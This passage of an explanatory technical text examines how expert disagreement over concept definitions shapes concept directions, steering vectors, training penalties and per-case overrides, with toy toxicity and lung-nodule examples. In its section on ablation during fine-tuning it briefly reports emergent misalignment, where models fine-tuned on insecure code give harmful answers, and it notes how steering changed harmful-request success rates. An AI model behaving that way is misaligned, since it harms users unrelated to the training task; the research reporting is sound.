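oʳ = softmax(Wʳσ)

The softmax function turns the result back into probabilities. Training compares each oʳ with that annotator's labels and adjusts the matrices and the rest of the network together. If one annotator often labels cats as dogs, that annotator's matrix can learn this pattern, so those labels distort the shared output less. After training, the developers remove the matrices and use σ alone.

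For a yes-or-no concept, σ reduces to a single number, and each annotator's prediction can only rise or fall steadily with it. The matrices can therefore represent radiologists who rank nodules in the same order but use different thresholds. If one radiologist counts spikes and another measures their length, they would rank the nodules differently, and the matrices can't represent their disagreement. That requires a separate output for each definition, computed directly from the image.

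Removing the matrices also brings back the question of whose definition the model should use. Rodrigues and Pereira designed the method for annotators who give noisy versions of one truth, so, like Dawid and Skene's procedure, it can treat a sound but different definition as bias. Developers could instead keep the matrices, so that a radiologist could see the value predicted for readers who share the radiologist's definition.

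Separate outputs, unlike a soft label, can distinguish disagreement caused by a blurred image from disagreement over definitions. But they need many labels from each person, and people with different definitions must label the same cases. The prostate study would barely meet these conditions. Its final dataset has about 70 images per annotator, and each set of images went to a single group of three. If one group marked "single cells" more often than another, the cause could be a looser definition or a different set of tumours.

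## Building a concept direction from disputed examples

If a model has no concept layer, the developer needs a concept direction, built from examples sorted into those that have the concept and those that lack it. Experts will usually sort most of the examples the same way. How the rest are sorted depends on the expert, and even a few of these examples can turn the direction enough to change what a correction does.

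### Two experts and 20 disputed comments

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to hostility and one that responds to swearing. A developer has 80 hostile comments without swearing, all with activations (4, 0), and 80 ordinary comments at (0, 0). Another 20 comments, at (1, 3), come from friends who swear at each other cheerfully. Expert A considers these toxic and expert B doesn't. The difference of means depends on whose labels the developer uses:

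| Label for the 20 disputed comments | Mean of toxic set | Mean of non-toxic set | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (expert A) | (3.4, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (3.4, 0.6) |
| Not toxic (expert B) | (4, 0) | (0.2, 0.6) | (3.8, −0.6) |
| 0.5, so each counts half in both sets | (3.67, 0.33) | (0.11, 0.33) | (3.56, 0) |

The experts' directions are only 19 degrees apart. Researchers usually report such angles as a cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here it is 0.95, even though the directions' second numbers have opposite signs. If an operator adds enough of A's direction to raise hostility by 4, swearing rises by 0.7. With B's direction, it falls by 0.6. Operators more often subtract the direction to reduce toxicity, which makes the model swear less with A's direction and more with B's.

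B probably never wanted that, because B thinks swearing is irrelevant to toxicity, not that it makes a comment less toxic. The direction overstates B's view because, by B's labels, all the swearing in these examples is in non-toxic comments. The developer can fix this by adding 20 hostile comments full of swearing, at (4, 3), that both experts call toxic. B's direction becomes (3.8, 0), which has no swearing component, and A's becomes (3.5, 1). The remaining 16-degree gap reflects the experts' actual disagreement.

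The soft label of 0.5 also gives a direction that does not include swearing, which is B's position, even though the label looks like a compromise. The developer would get the same direction, apart from its length, by discarding the disputed comments.

Even this result depends on the two clear sets being the same size. With 120 hostile comments and 40 ordinary ones, the same 0.5 labels give a direction of (3.57, −0.37), so steering towards toxicity lowers swearing again. This happens because, in the regression in *Navigating Neural Space*, each case affects the direction in proportion to the distance between its label and the average label. A label of 0.5 therefore has no effect only if the average label is also 0.5.

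Some disputes don't turn the direction. If the 20 comments had been mildly hostile without swearing, at (2, 0), both experts would have got the same direction, (3.6, 0). Experts who differ only in their threshold can therefore share a direction. The direction turns only when the disputed cases have some property that the clear cases lack.

How far the direction turns depends on how many disputed cases the developer happened to collect. With 5 instead of 20, the two experts' directions are 5 degrees apart, and with 80 they are 54 degrees apart. It also depends on the method used to compute the direction. A classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between the two sets gives (2, 2) for A and (3.6, −1.2) for B, which are 63 degrees apart. Only the examples closest to the boundary affect this classifier, so one disputed comment would turn the direction as far as 20 do.

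In practice, classifiers of this type tolerate some errors, which reduces the effect. The choice of classifier still matters because the original software for finding concept directions uses this type by default, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

### How directions vary without any dispute

To interpret a gap of 19 degrees, the developer needs to know how far one expert's direction would move by chance. Wenkmann and Garreau studied one source of this movement, the random examples that stand in for "everything without the concept". They kept the concept examples fixed, drew between 10 and 300 random examples, and computed 50 directions at each size. They then added up the variances of the direction's components.

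This total fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, in models of images, tables, text, and images combined with text. Wenkmann and Garreau also proved the result for a direction β_N found by logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier. Under mild conditions, as N grows,

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

Here β_∞ is the direction that unlimited random examples would give, and Σ is a fixed table of variances and covariances. Using ten times as many examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

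The method for building the direction affected how much extra examples helped. In Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves for one layer of an image network, the variance at 300 random examples was 0.03 for the difference of means, 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.50 for the default classifier. More examples would barely lower the last figure, perhaps because that classifier's training is itself partly random. For steering, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as the budget allows.

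The advice is different when the goal is only to score how much a model depends on a concept. The usual score is the share of inputs for which a small step along the direction raises the model's output. For some inputs, the effect is so close to zero that a tiny change in the direction reverses its sign, and the score often stopped getting more stable as N grew. Averaging the scores from several smaller runs worked better.

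As with a concept layer, more data doesn't resolve a dispute between experts. If A and B label ten times as many comments in the same proportions, the gap stays at 19 degrees. Wenkmann and Garreau's main experiments couldn't have shown such a gap, because they used one fixed set of examples that clearly had the concept.

The source of the examples can matter more than their number. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which directions built for the same concept from different image collections had low cosine similarity. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a direction can have different effects in different layers, mix in related concepts, and depend on where the concept appears in the image.

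### The same labels with different prompts

In language models, the wording around the examples is also a source of variation. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using a version of Llama 2 and 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset covers one behaviour or attitude, and each question has one answer that shows it and one that doesn't. They calculated each steering vector, a concept direction used for steering, as the difference in means between the two kinds of answer.

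They built vectors from the same 250 questions, with the same labels, using seven types of prompt. The prompts differed in whether they contained the answer, whether they gave an instruction before the question, and whether they gave five worked examples before it. The vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (angles between 86 and 31 degrees), so even the closest two were further apart than the directions of A and B.

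Yet all seven prompt types steered about equally well on average. With thousands of dimensions, two vectors can differ mostly in ways that hardly affect the answer, so a large angle between them doesn't prove that the two corrections behave differently. In the two-expert example, directions separated by only a small angle have opposite effects on one property. The angle is a reason to check what each direction does, but it doesn't replace that check.

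The number of examples mattered too. With 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples, vectors from a single prompt type varied so much that Braun and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from chance. With 200 to 500, vectors from repeated draws had cosine similarities above 0.99, so they were at most about 8 degrees apart. A 19-degree gap between two experts' vectors would be clearly larger than that variation, provided both experts' examples were used with the same prompt.

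### Predicting how well a direction steers

Steering often failed even when its average effect was good. It made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across the 36 datasets. Braun and colleagues found that they could partly predict the failures from the training examples. For each one, they subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other and compared the difference with the steering vector. These differences pointed in much the same direction as the vector in the datasets where steering worked best, but many were scattered or even perpendicular to it in the datasets where steering worked worst.

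The same check can help find disputed examples. Under A's labels, the difference between a clear toxic comment and an ordinary one has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with A's direction, compared with 0.48 for a disputed comment. A developer could list the examples that fit worst and ask a second expert about them, though a poor fit could also come from a mislabelled example or unusual wording. In a master's thesis on this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to behaviours that no single direction represents well, which can happen even when everyone defines the concept the same way.

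Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = |v|² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector v, and the denominator adds up the variance of every activation within each set. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's answers, and 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets. In artificial activations with a known true direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true one, which may explain why it predicts steering. Nobody has shown that raising the ratio improves steering.

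A contested concept has no single true direction to match, and one definition can have a higher ratio for reasons unrelated to its merits. The ratio is about 4 for A and 9 for B, largely because B's toxic comments are all alike, while A's include two different sorts. Leaving out the disputed comments would raise the ratio without limit, because each set would then consist of identical points. A team that tries several sets of labels and keeps whichever steers best will tend to choose narrow definitions and easy examples.

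*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of examples can matter. The researchers used seven datasets to build directions for refusing requests, with the same method and number of examples for each. On one model, the average share of prompts whose outcome a direction could reverse ranged from 73% to 99%, depending on the dataset. They recommend using examples from the model's own fine-tuning data. For a contested concept, this would probably favour the definition the developer's labellers already applied.

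### Broader and narrower definitions

Experts often disagree because one definition is broader than the other. For example, every nodule that meets a strict definition of "spiculated" also meets a broad one, but not the other way round. It would be useful if concept directions showed which definition contains the other.

Mathematics allows a clean test because its definitions are exact and nobody disputes which concepts include others. A group is a set with an operation that follows certain rules, and an abelian group is one where the order in which two elements are combined makes no difference, as with adding integers. Every abelian group is a group, but some groups aren't abelian.

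*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) builds directions for 201 mathematical concepts. A language model wrote up to 90 texts about each concept. Gangloff averaged the activations at the end of each concept's texts and subtracted the average over all concepts.

The directions reflected how closely two concepts were related. On a broader structure's direction, texts about a structure three steps away scored 42% as high as the broader structure's own texts, and texts about one five steps away scored 26% as high. But the scores didn't show which structure was broader. Texts about the narrower structure should score higher on the broader one's direction than the reverse, but they did in only 54% to 59% of pairs, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance. Texts about the group of rearrangements of three objects, which isn't abelian, even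 scored higher on the "abelian group" direction than texts about the integers, which form an abelian group under addition.

The models did represent the difference between members and non-members. Gangloff trained a classifier on activations from short statements that an object belongs to a structure. The classifier scored true statements above near misses, such as the claim that the rearrangements of three objects form an abelian group, in about 85% of pairs for a smaller model and 98% for a larger one. A difference of means also worked much better when Gangloff built it from questions about particular objects and compared members with non-members. On such questions, it ranked a member above a non-member 82% to 89% of the time, compared with 44% to 52% for the original directions.

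This is a reason to build directions from experts' labels on specific cases, including near misses, instead of from general texts about the concept. General texts about "toxicity" might give A and B nearly the same direction, because both experts talk about the same subject, and this would hide their disagreement about where toxicity ends. The evidence is limited because even the improved directions got at most two of six especially close comparisons right on longer texts, and because clinical concepts lack the exact definitions that made this test possible.

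### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to have built separate concept directions from different experts' labels, in medicine or in language models, and compared the resulting corrections. The closest experiment, in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022), concerns film recommendations. It started from the observation that one person may call slapstick "funny" while another uses the word for dry political satire.

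Göpfert and colleagues use one direction with a separate threshold for each user when users differ only in their threshold. If users differ in what they mean by the concept, Göpfert and colleagues split them into groups and fit a direction to each group's tags. They then move each user to the group whose direction best explains that user's tags, and repeat the fitting and moving until the groups stop changing. This works without knowing in advance which users share a definition.

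To check it, they merged tags with different meanings, such as "parody", "satire" and "dark humor", into a single tag, with each user keeping to one meaning. On four merged tags, using one training method, a single direction was 63% to 72% accurate at predicting which films a user had tagged, while separate directions were 83% to 89% accurate. Part of such a gain can be spurious, because several directions can fit chance patterns better than one. For a tag that only recorded whether a film came out in an odd year, accuracy rose from 51% to 59%. The improvement on the merged tags was about twice as large, so most of it was probably real.

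Another dataset came from 100 people who had directly compared films on 60 attributes. A single direction per attribute had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the judgements of people left out of training. Using a separate direction for each meaning of an attribute raised the correlation to 0.67. The method found an average of about four meanings per attribute.

Göpfert and colleagues also compared corrections. A simulated user asks for something "more funny", and the system adds a multiple of the matching direction to its estimate of the user's tastes, much as an operator steers a language model. For a tag with three meanings, separate directions led to better recommendations than a single one, at least in simulations where tastes didn't follow a simple linear formula. No real users took part in this step, and film fans are not experts whose labels decide a diagnosis. But the experiment shows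 that the comparison is practical when many people have labelled enough of the same material.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told a language model to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, then built 33 directions under each instruction from the same pairs of words. The direction from "conservative" to "liberal" had a cosine similarity with the direction from "bad" to "good" of 0.39 under the liberal instruction and −0.47 under the conservative one.

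These differences also appeared in the side effects of steering. Kozlowski and colleagues steered along one direction and measured how the model's ratings changed on another, for 1,056 combinations. When two directions were more closely aligned under one persona, steering along one tended to have a larger effect on the other under that persona, with a correlation of 0.69. This matches the two-expert example, where the important difference was the effect on swearing. But the personas reflect a model's picture of liberals and conservatives, not labels from actual liberals and conservatives. The directions also changed even though the examples didn't, which is a reason to keep the system prompt fixed when comparing experts.

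*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) learns a vector for each annotator instead of for the concept. Training moves the vectors of annotators who consistently disagree further apart. Researchers could use those distances to group experts before building a concept direction for each group, though the distances don't show what effect a correction would have.

### Comparing the gap between experts with each expert's own spread

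A team with two experts and a few hundred cases could run the missing test as follows:

1. Have both experts label the same cases, including near misses and cases that separate the disputed property from the rest of the concept.
2. Build one direction per expert by the difference of means, with the same layer, prompt and reading position for both, and measure the angle between them.
3. Resample the cases. Draw as many as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Rebuild both directions, and repeat this a thousand times or so.
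4. Measure how far each expert's resampled directions differ from one another, and compare this spread with the gap between the experts.
5. Apply both directions to new cases and compare the model's outputs.

In the two-expert example, resampling the 180 comments moves A's direction by about 2.3 degrees (one standard deviation) and B's by about 1.9. Two resampled versions of the same expert's direction typically differ by 2 or 3 degrees, so the 19-degree gap between the experts is clearly more than chance. With only 18 comments in the same proportions, the gap would be much less certain, because about one resample in eight would contain no disputed comments and the experts' directions would then be identical.

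Many medical datasets would be too small for this. The Glasgow consultants and the prostate pathologists labelled about 60 to 70 cases each, well below the 200 examples at which steering vectors became stable in Braun and colleagues' experiments. The right number will differ between models and concepts, but a team can tell from the resampling whether it has enough examples.

Comparing the gap with the spread can also miss a real difference. Both experts labelled the same cases, so an unusual sample of cases shifts both directions together, and a small but consistent gap could be narrower than either expert's spread. A fairer check is to randomly swap the two experts' labels on each case where they disagreed, then rebuild both directions. Repeating this many times shows how large the gap would be if the experts were interchangeable. In the example, that gap averages about 3 degrees.

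Neither check shows whether an expert would give the same labels next month. To test that, each expert has to label some of the cases twice, as the radiologists did with lung nodules. The team can then build a direction from each session's labels. If A and B really use different definitions, A's two directions should be much closer to each other than to B's.

Last, the team should adjust the strength of each direction until both have the same effect on cases the experts agree about. Otherwise a difference in the outputs might only mean that one vector is longer. The team should also judge the outputs, because activations can move a long way without changing the text. When Gangloff inserted one sentence about a mathematical concept into a text, the score on that concept's direction rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and an AI judge noticed the change. Steering raised the score by 0.21, but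 the judge noticed almost nothing. Two experts' directions could differ clearly in the activations and still lead to the same text, so the choice between them wouldn't matter for that correction.

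## Removing or penalizing a disputed concept during training

Training a correction into a model builds one definition of the concept into its parameters. It also raises the question of whether the model should use the concept at all.

Whether a model may use a concept is a separate question from what the concept covers. Two dermatologists could give every photograph the same label for skin tone, with a kappa of 1, and still disagree about whether a melanoma detector may take skin tone into account, because one considers it a shortcut and the other considers it evidence. Measures of agreement can't detect this dispute because they only compare labels.

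### Penalizing reliance on a concept

Dreyer and colleagues start with a trained model and compute the concept direction v at one layer. They freeze that layer and the layers below it, because further training could otherwise move the concept to another direction. They then train the upper layers for ten more passes through the data on the task loss plus a penalty equal to the squared rate at which the output changes along v.

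If the model chooses between several answers, s(z) is a list of scores, and a second list, m, selects the answers to penalize:

L = L(task) + λ(∇[m · s(z)] · v)²

For example, m can be 1 for "tench", a kind of fish, and 0 for everything else. Dreyer and colleagues used this to make an image classifier ignore timestamps when it identified tench, without making it worse at recognising digital clocks. A medical developer could do the same if clinicians accept age as evidence for one diagnosis but not for another.

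In one test, researchers hid a message in the pixel values of skin lesion images from a single diagnostic class, and the networks learned to rely on it. With the message in every test image, one network classified 34.9% of them correctly. Penalizing this reliance raised its accuracy to 57.0%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 74.3%. Two other networks lost 3.3 and 5.5 percentage points on clean images. Such losses can occur because useful concepts overlap with the direction being penalized. If experts dispute the concept, the overlap may include the property that one of them thinks doesn't belong to it.

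Dreyer and colleagues could decide for themselves which concept was unwanted, because nobody would defend diagnosing cancer from a hidden message. Their result shows that a penalty can work when nobody disputes what the concept means or that it is irrelevant.

Yan, Yu and colleagues, in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, apply a similar penalty to named concepts. They turn a trained network into a kind of bottleneck model, with concept scores c and diagnosis ŷ. A user fills in a table H, with 1 for each unwanted concept and 0 for the rest, and training adds

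λ Σⱼ (Hⱼ · ∂ŷ/∂cⱼ)²

A single rule, such as "never focus on rulers", covers the whole dataset. In one training set, every melanoma image had dark corners caused by the camera equipment. The researchers themselves wrote a rule telling the model to ignore the corners, which raised accuracy on differently distributed test images from 60.9% to 83.2%.

### Rewarding reliance on clinical concepts

Instead of naming what is irrelevant, developers can reward the model for using what is relevant. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, call their version LCRReg. Its loss is

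L = βL(task) + α(1 − cos(z, Pz))

where Pz is the part of the activations z that lies within the space of the chosen concept directions. The added term is zero when all of z lies there. With a single concept, activations that point exactly along the direction or exactly against it both give zero, so the loss rewards a clear "present" or "absent" and discourages everything else.

To find the directions, Corbetta and colleagues cut lesions out of annotated photographs of the retina and pasted them onto healthy ones. For comparison, they pasted patches of healthy tissue in the same way. This gave 128 pairs that differed mainly in the lesion. The network learned to detect diabetic eye disease from another collection of photographs, which needed no concept labels.

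Average accuracy on five further collections rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy on the collection used for training fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. Adding the same reward to a concept-based model raised its average on the five collections from 59.8% to 61.2%. These gains are small, and the right strength for the reward was hard to find. When the team tuned the settings on data with artificial markers, the search selected ones that let the network exploit the markers, so they had to use settings from an experiment with simple shapes instead.

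Corbetta and colleagues chose microaneurysms as the relevant concept, which was uncontroversial because they are an early sign of the disease. The people who outlined them in the source photographs determined what counted as a microaneurysm. Krause and colleagues found that ophthalmologists often miss microaneurysms, so another team's outlines might give a somewhat different direction.

The method used to compute the direction also matters. Classifier weights worked best on the eye photographs, although Dreyer and colleagues found that the difference of means matched the true change in activations much more closely (a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6). Classifier weights also put the two experts' directions much further apart, so a developer who chooses them for their performance may increase the effect of the experts' disagreement.

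Suppose a toxicity detector is trained with this reward. For the disputed comment at (1, 3), which contains friendly swearing, the added term is 0.52 with expert A's direction and 0.84 with expert B's. Training with B's direction would push harder to change how the model represents the comment, even though B considers it harmless.

Rewards also don't prevent a model from using a shortcut. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods on images with a telltale square in one corner. The feedback marked regions of the image, not concept directions. On pictures of clothing, penalizing use of the square raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, while rewarding the model for using the clothing left it at 58.2%. Friedrich and colleagues point out that people can usually say what is irrelevant more easily than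 they can list everything relevant, which is another argument for penalties. But a model that stops using one shortcut may move to another. On skin images, penalizing coloured patches revealed that the model was also using dark corners.

### Removing concepts and retraining

A bottleneck model lets people delete a concept outright. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, found that deletion alone often isn't enough, because other concepts carry the same information or because the model depended too heavily on the deleted one. Their method, CBDebug, has four steps:

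1. People mark the concepts that the model shouldn't use, and the developer removes them.
2. The old concept predictor scores every training image for the removed concepts.
3. The developer shuffles the answers among the images, which breaks any link between answers and removed concepts. A classifier then estimates the probability η that a given combination came from the shuffled data, and the image gets the weight η/(1 − η).
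4. The developer mixes pictures of the removed concepts into images with low weights, and retrains the model on the weighted set.

Suppose 100 bird photographs show 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 5 landbirds on water and 45 landbirds on land. Shuffling the backgrounds among the photographs would give about 25 of each combination. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of 25/45 (0.56), and a waterbird on land gets 25/5 (5). With these weights, the background no longer helps the model predict the bird.

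Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of bottleneck model on bird photographs of this sort. One shows each concept as a set of image patches, and the other names it in words. The table gives accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each model did worst:

| Training | Concepts shown as patches | Concepts named in words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
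| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Six computer science graduate students, two for each trained model, served as the experts who marked the concepts. On the patches, their average agreement was 97.9% for birds and 82.4% for a similar task with cats and dogs. On the words, it was only 51.4% and 44.8%. The students saw the same words and had to mark those that seemed irrelevant or not causal, so much of this disagreement was probably about what the model should be allowed to use. For example, "forest" describes the background, but a birdwatcher would reasonably count habitat as evidence.

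Enouen and Galhotra note that retraining can still work when agreement is low. It did on average, but the 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. Some of that spread comes from randomness in training, and some may come from students removing different concepts.

The test on skin lesions used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to decide which concepts were spurious, meaning that a skin cancer detector should ignore them. No dermatologist took part. With those choices, the detector's score for ranking malignant lesions above benign ones rose from 39.3 to 58.0, where guessing gives 50.

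### Ablating a direction during fine-tuning

Developers can ablate a concept direction while they fine-tune a language model on a new task. At each training step, they remove the activations' component along that direction before the later layers process them. The model then can't reduce the loss by producing more of the concept in earlier layers, so it has to learn the task in some other way.

Ablating either expert's direction removes nearly the same amount from a clearly hostile comment at (4, 0) (3.94 for A's and 3.95 for B's). But for the disputed comment at (1, 3), ablating A's direction removes 1.51, about three times the 0.52 removed by ablating B's.

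Even ablating A's own direction doesn't quite produce the result A wants. The disputed comment ends up at (−0.48, 2.74), with hostility below zero but most of its swearing intact. A considers both hostility and swearing toxic, and a single direction can only remove a fixed mixture of them, so an expert with a broad definition may need several directions.

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues ablated unwanted concepts during fine-tuning to keep models from learning unintended lessons (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*). One such lesson is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduces such effects, but someone must first recognise and label the unwanted concept.

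Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation also removes legitimate uses of the concept. They want to remove only the new link between the concept and the task. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern P in how its parameters changed. It then discards that model and fine-tunes again from the start, removing the pattern from each gradient g:

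g′ = g − ⟨g, P⟩P

Training can't strengthen the pattern, but it doesn't remove what the model had already learned of it. With a large coding model, GRASP eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance gain on the task. With a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

GRASP needs no labels to find the pattern, so no expert defines the concept in advance, but people still have to inspect the pattern and judge whether it is unwanted. In a third experiment, the training data was financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users. GRASP more than halved the model's political drift, which the researchers had decided was a fault. GRASP may miss a subtle bias, because its mathematical guarantee assumes that the unwanted pattern is much stronger than the task.

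### Whether the model may use the concept

Researchers use different standards when they call a correlation "spurious", though they often treat the label as a fact about the data. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed how machine learning papers use the word and found four standards. A correlation may count as spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human wouldn't use it, or because using it causes harm.

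These standards can conflict. Suppose skin tone predicts melanoma in a clinic's records. A dermatologist may consider skin tone relevant because melanoma is less common in people with dark skin, and the pattern may also hold in other clinics. But if the model lowers its risk estimate for patients with dark skin, it may miss cancers in a group that doctors already tend to diagnose late. Collecting more labels can't settle which standard should take priority.

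Yan and colleagues declared "dark skin" a confounder and penalized it. They built the concept from 50 positive and 50 negative examples, then tested the model on people with different skin tones. Its score for ranking malignant lesions above benign ones rose from 57.9 to 60.0 on dark skin and from 64.1 to 65.3 on light skin. The gain on dark skin is only slightly larger than the standard deviations of about 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. The result also shows only that ignoring the concept helped accuracy on this dataset, so someone who considers skin tone legitimate evidence could accept it and still object to penalizing the concept.

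*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues that medical models may need to represent age, sex or race. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so an accurate model's predictions will differ by sex. If a developer forces predictions to be statistically independent of group, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is. For a disease that affects 10% of one group and 2% of the other, they must add up to at least 8 percentage points. A model should also be less confident when denser tissue makes an image harder to read.

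This argument is strongest against erasing all information about a group. A concept penalty is less restrictive, because predictions can still differ between groups through other features. For instance, Yan and colleagues' penalty stops the diagnosis from responding directly to the "dark skin" score, but the scores for clinical concepts may still depend on skin tone. That dependence may be useful if the same pigment looks different on different skin, or harmful if the scores are less accurate on dark skin.

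Developers should therefore ask experts both whether the concept is present in a case and whether the answer should change if only the concept changed. If experts agree on the labels but not on how the model may use the concept, relabelling the data won't help. A class-specific penalty may help if they object only to certain uses, and a method like GRASP suits cases where experts accept the concept as evidence but think the training data exaggerates its importance.

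### Why a trained-in correction is hard to reverse

A correction made during training is hard to undo, because training changes many parameters at once and mixes the correction with everything else the model learns. To undo it, the developer has to return to a copy saved before the correction and lose any later training. An operator who corrects a model at run time can get the original model back by setting the correction's strength to zero.

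A successful penalty also makes run-time correction less useful. It trains the upper layers not to respond to changes along v, so adding v at that layer afterwards has little effect. If the model was trained with A's definition and B objects, B can't restore the concept by steering. Serving both experts would require two versions of the model.

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to correct. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a method that adds a concept direction during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the unwanted trait, training builds less of the trait into the parameters. They applied the method to hallucination, the tendency to make things up, in three language models. At the highest strength, hallucination scores were still 70% or more, but the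 share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61–91% to 4–22%.

That side effect was welcome, but with the direction for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run. An operator can switch off the run-time version, but Tang and colleagues didn't run the same safety tests on it, so we don't know whether it has fewer side effects.

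*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) shows that a concept erased from an image generator can return when someone later fine-tunes the generator for another purpose. So a developer may lose a correction by accident even if they can't cleanly undo it on purpose.

### Penalizing only what the experts share

Because of this, there is a good case for training in only the part of a correction that all the experts accept. Suppose a model ranks comments by how interesting readers will find them, and the platform doesn't want toxicity to raise a comment's rank. The score is hostility plus swearing, so the readout's weights are (1, 1). The table shows the scores after the smallest change to the weights that brings the penalty to zero:

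| Direction penalized | New weights | Hostile comment (4, 0) | Disputed comment (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Expert A's | (−0.14, 0.80) | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Expert B's | (0.18, 1.13) | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| From agreed comments only | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Both experts' | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing the direction from the agreed comments gives the hostile comment exactly the same score as an ordinary one, which both experts want. No other single direction does this. The model can still use swearing, so an operator can correct for it at run time for users who share A's view. Penalizing both directions satisfies A on both comments, but it also removes everything this small model had learned. A real network has far more dimensions and would lose less, but removing too much can still damage related concepts. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026),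 making an image generator unlearn "dog" without a safeguard also damaged "cat".

Friedrich and colleagues' experiments give some support for a partial correction. When the feedback marked only part of the telltale square, the basic penalty improved accuracy on handwritten digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for complete feedback. On clothing, it improved accuracy by 24.2 points with partial feedback and 31.1 with complete feedback. Some other methods lost much more with partial feedback. When the feedback marked arbitrary regions, one method's accuracy on clothing fell 37.3 points below the uncorrected model's. Incomplete feedback may therefore be much safer than wrong feedback, although a disputed concept is harder to mark in part than a meaningless square.

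The developer must also select agreed cases carefully. If the previous section's 20 hostile comments full of swearing were added, the direction computed from all the agreed comments would become (4, 0.6), close to A's, because the developer has excluded the friendly swearing as disputed and every remaining comment with swearing is hostile. To keep the direction neutral, the developer should use agreed comments without swearing or make swearing equally common in the two sets.

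The part of the concept that all the experts agree on also shrinks as the panel grows. The four lung radiologists all agreed on only about a third of the nodules that at least one of them had marked. Requiring unanimity lets the expert with the narrowest definition overrule the others, and leaves out the people whom a broader definition would protect. If friendly-looking swearing drives some users off the platform, penalizing only hostility doesn't help them. The developer would then need to correct for swearing at run time or justify using A's broader definition in training despite B's objection.

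## Correcting one prediction when experts would correct it differently

Overriding one concept for one patient affects only that patient, unlike a correction made in training, and nobody has to agree on a definition first. But two clinicians can get different answers from the same model for the same scan.

### One nodule, two overrides

Suppose a bottleneck model computes the log-odds of cancer (the logit) for a lung nodule from two concepts:

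logit = −1 + 2 × margin + 1 × shape

A margin of 1 means spiculated and 0 means smooth, while a shape of 1 means irregular and 0 means round. The nodule has a few short spikes, and the model predicts 0.5 for both concepts. A reader with a broad definition of spiculation enters 1 for the margin, a reader with a strict definition enters 0, and a third who can't decide enters 0.5.

| Margin | Logit | Probability of cancer |
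|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (model's prediction) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 (broad reader) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 (strict reader) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 (undecided reader) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

If the clinic offers a biopsy above 50%, the patient gets one from the broad reader and not from the strict one.

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the effect of a correction in a linear model like this one as the entered value minus the predicted value, times the concept's weight. The broad reader moves the logit by (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1, and the strict reader moves it by −1. The gap between two readers who both override depends only on their entries and the weight, because the predicted value cancels. A more accurate concept predictor therefore wouldn't narrow the gap. Here the gap is 2, which makes the odds of cancer 7.4 times as high for the broad reader as for the strict one. The same dispute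 about shape, which has half the weight, would give cancer probabilities of 73% and 50%.

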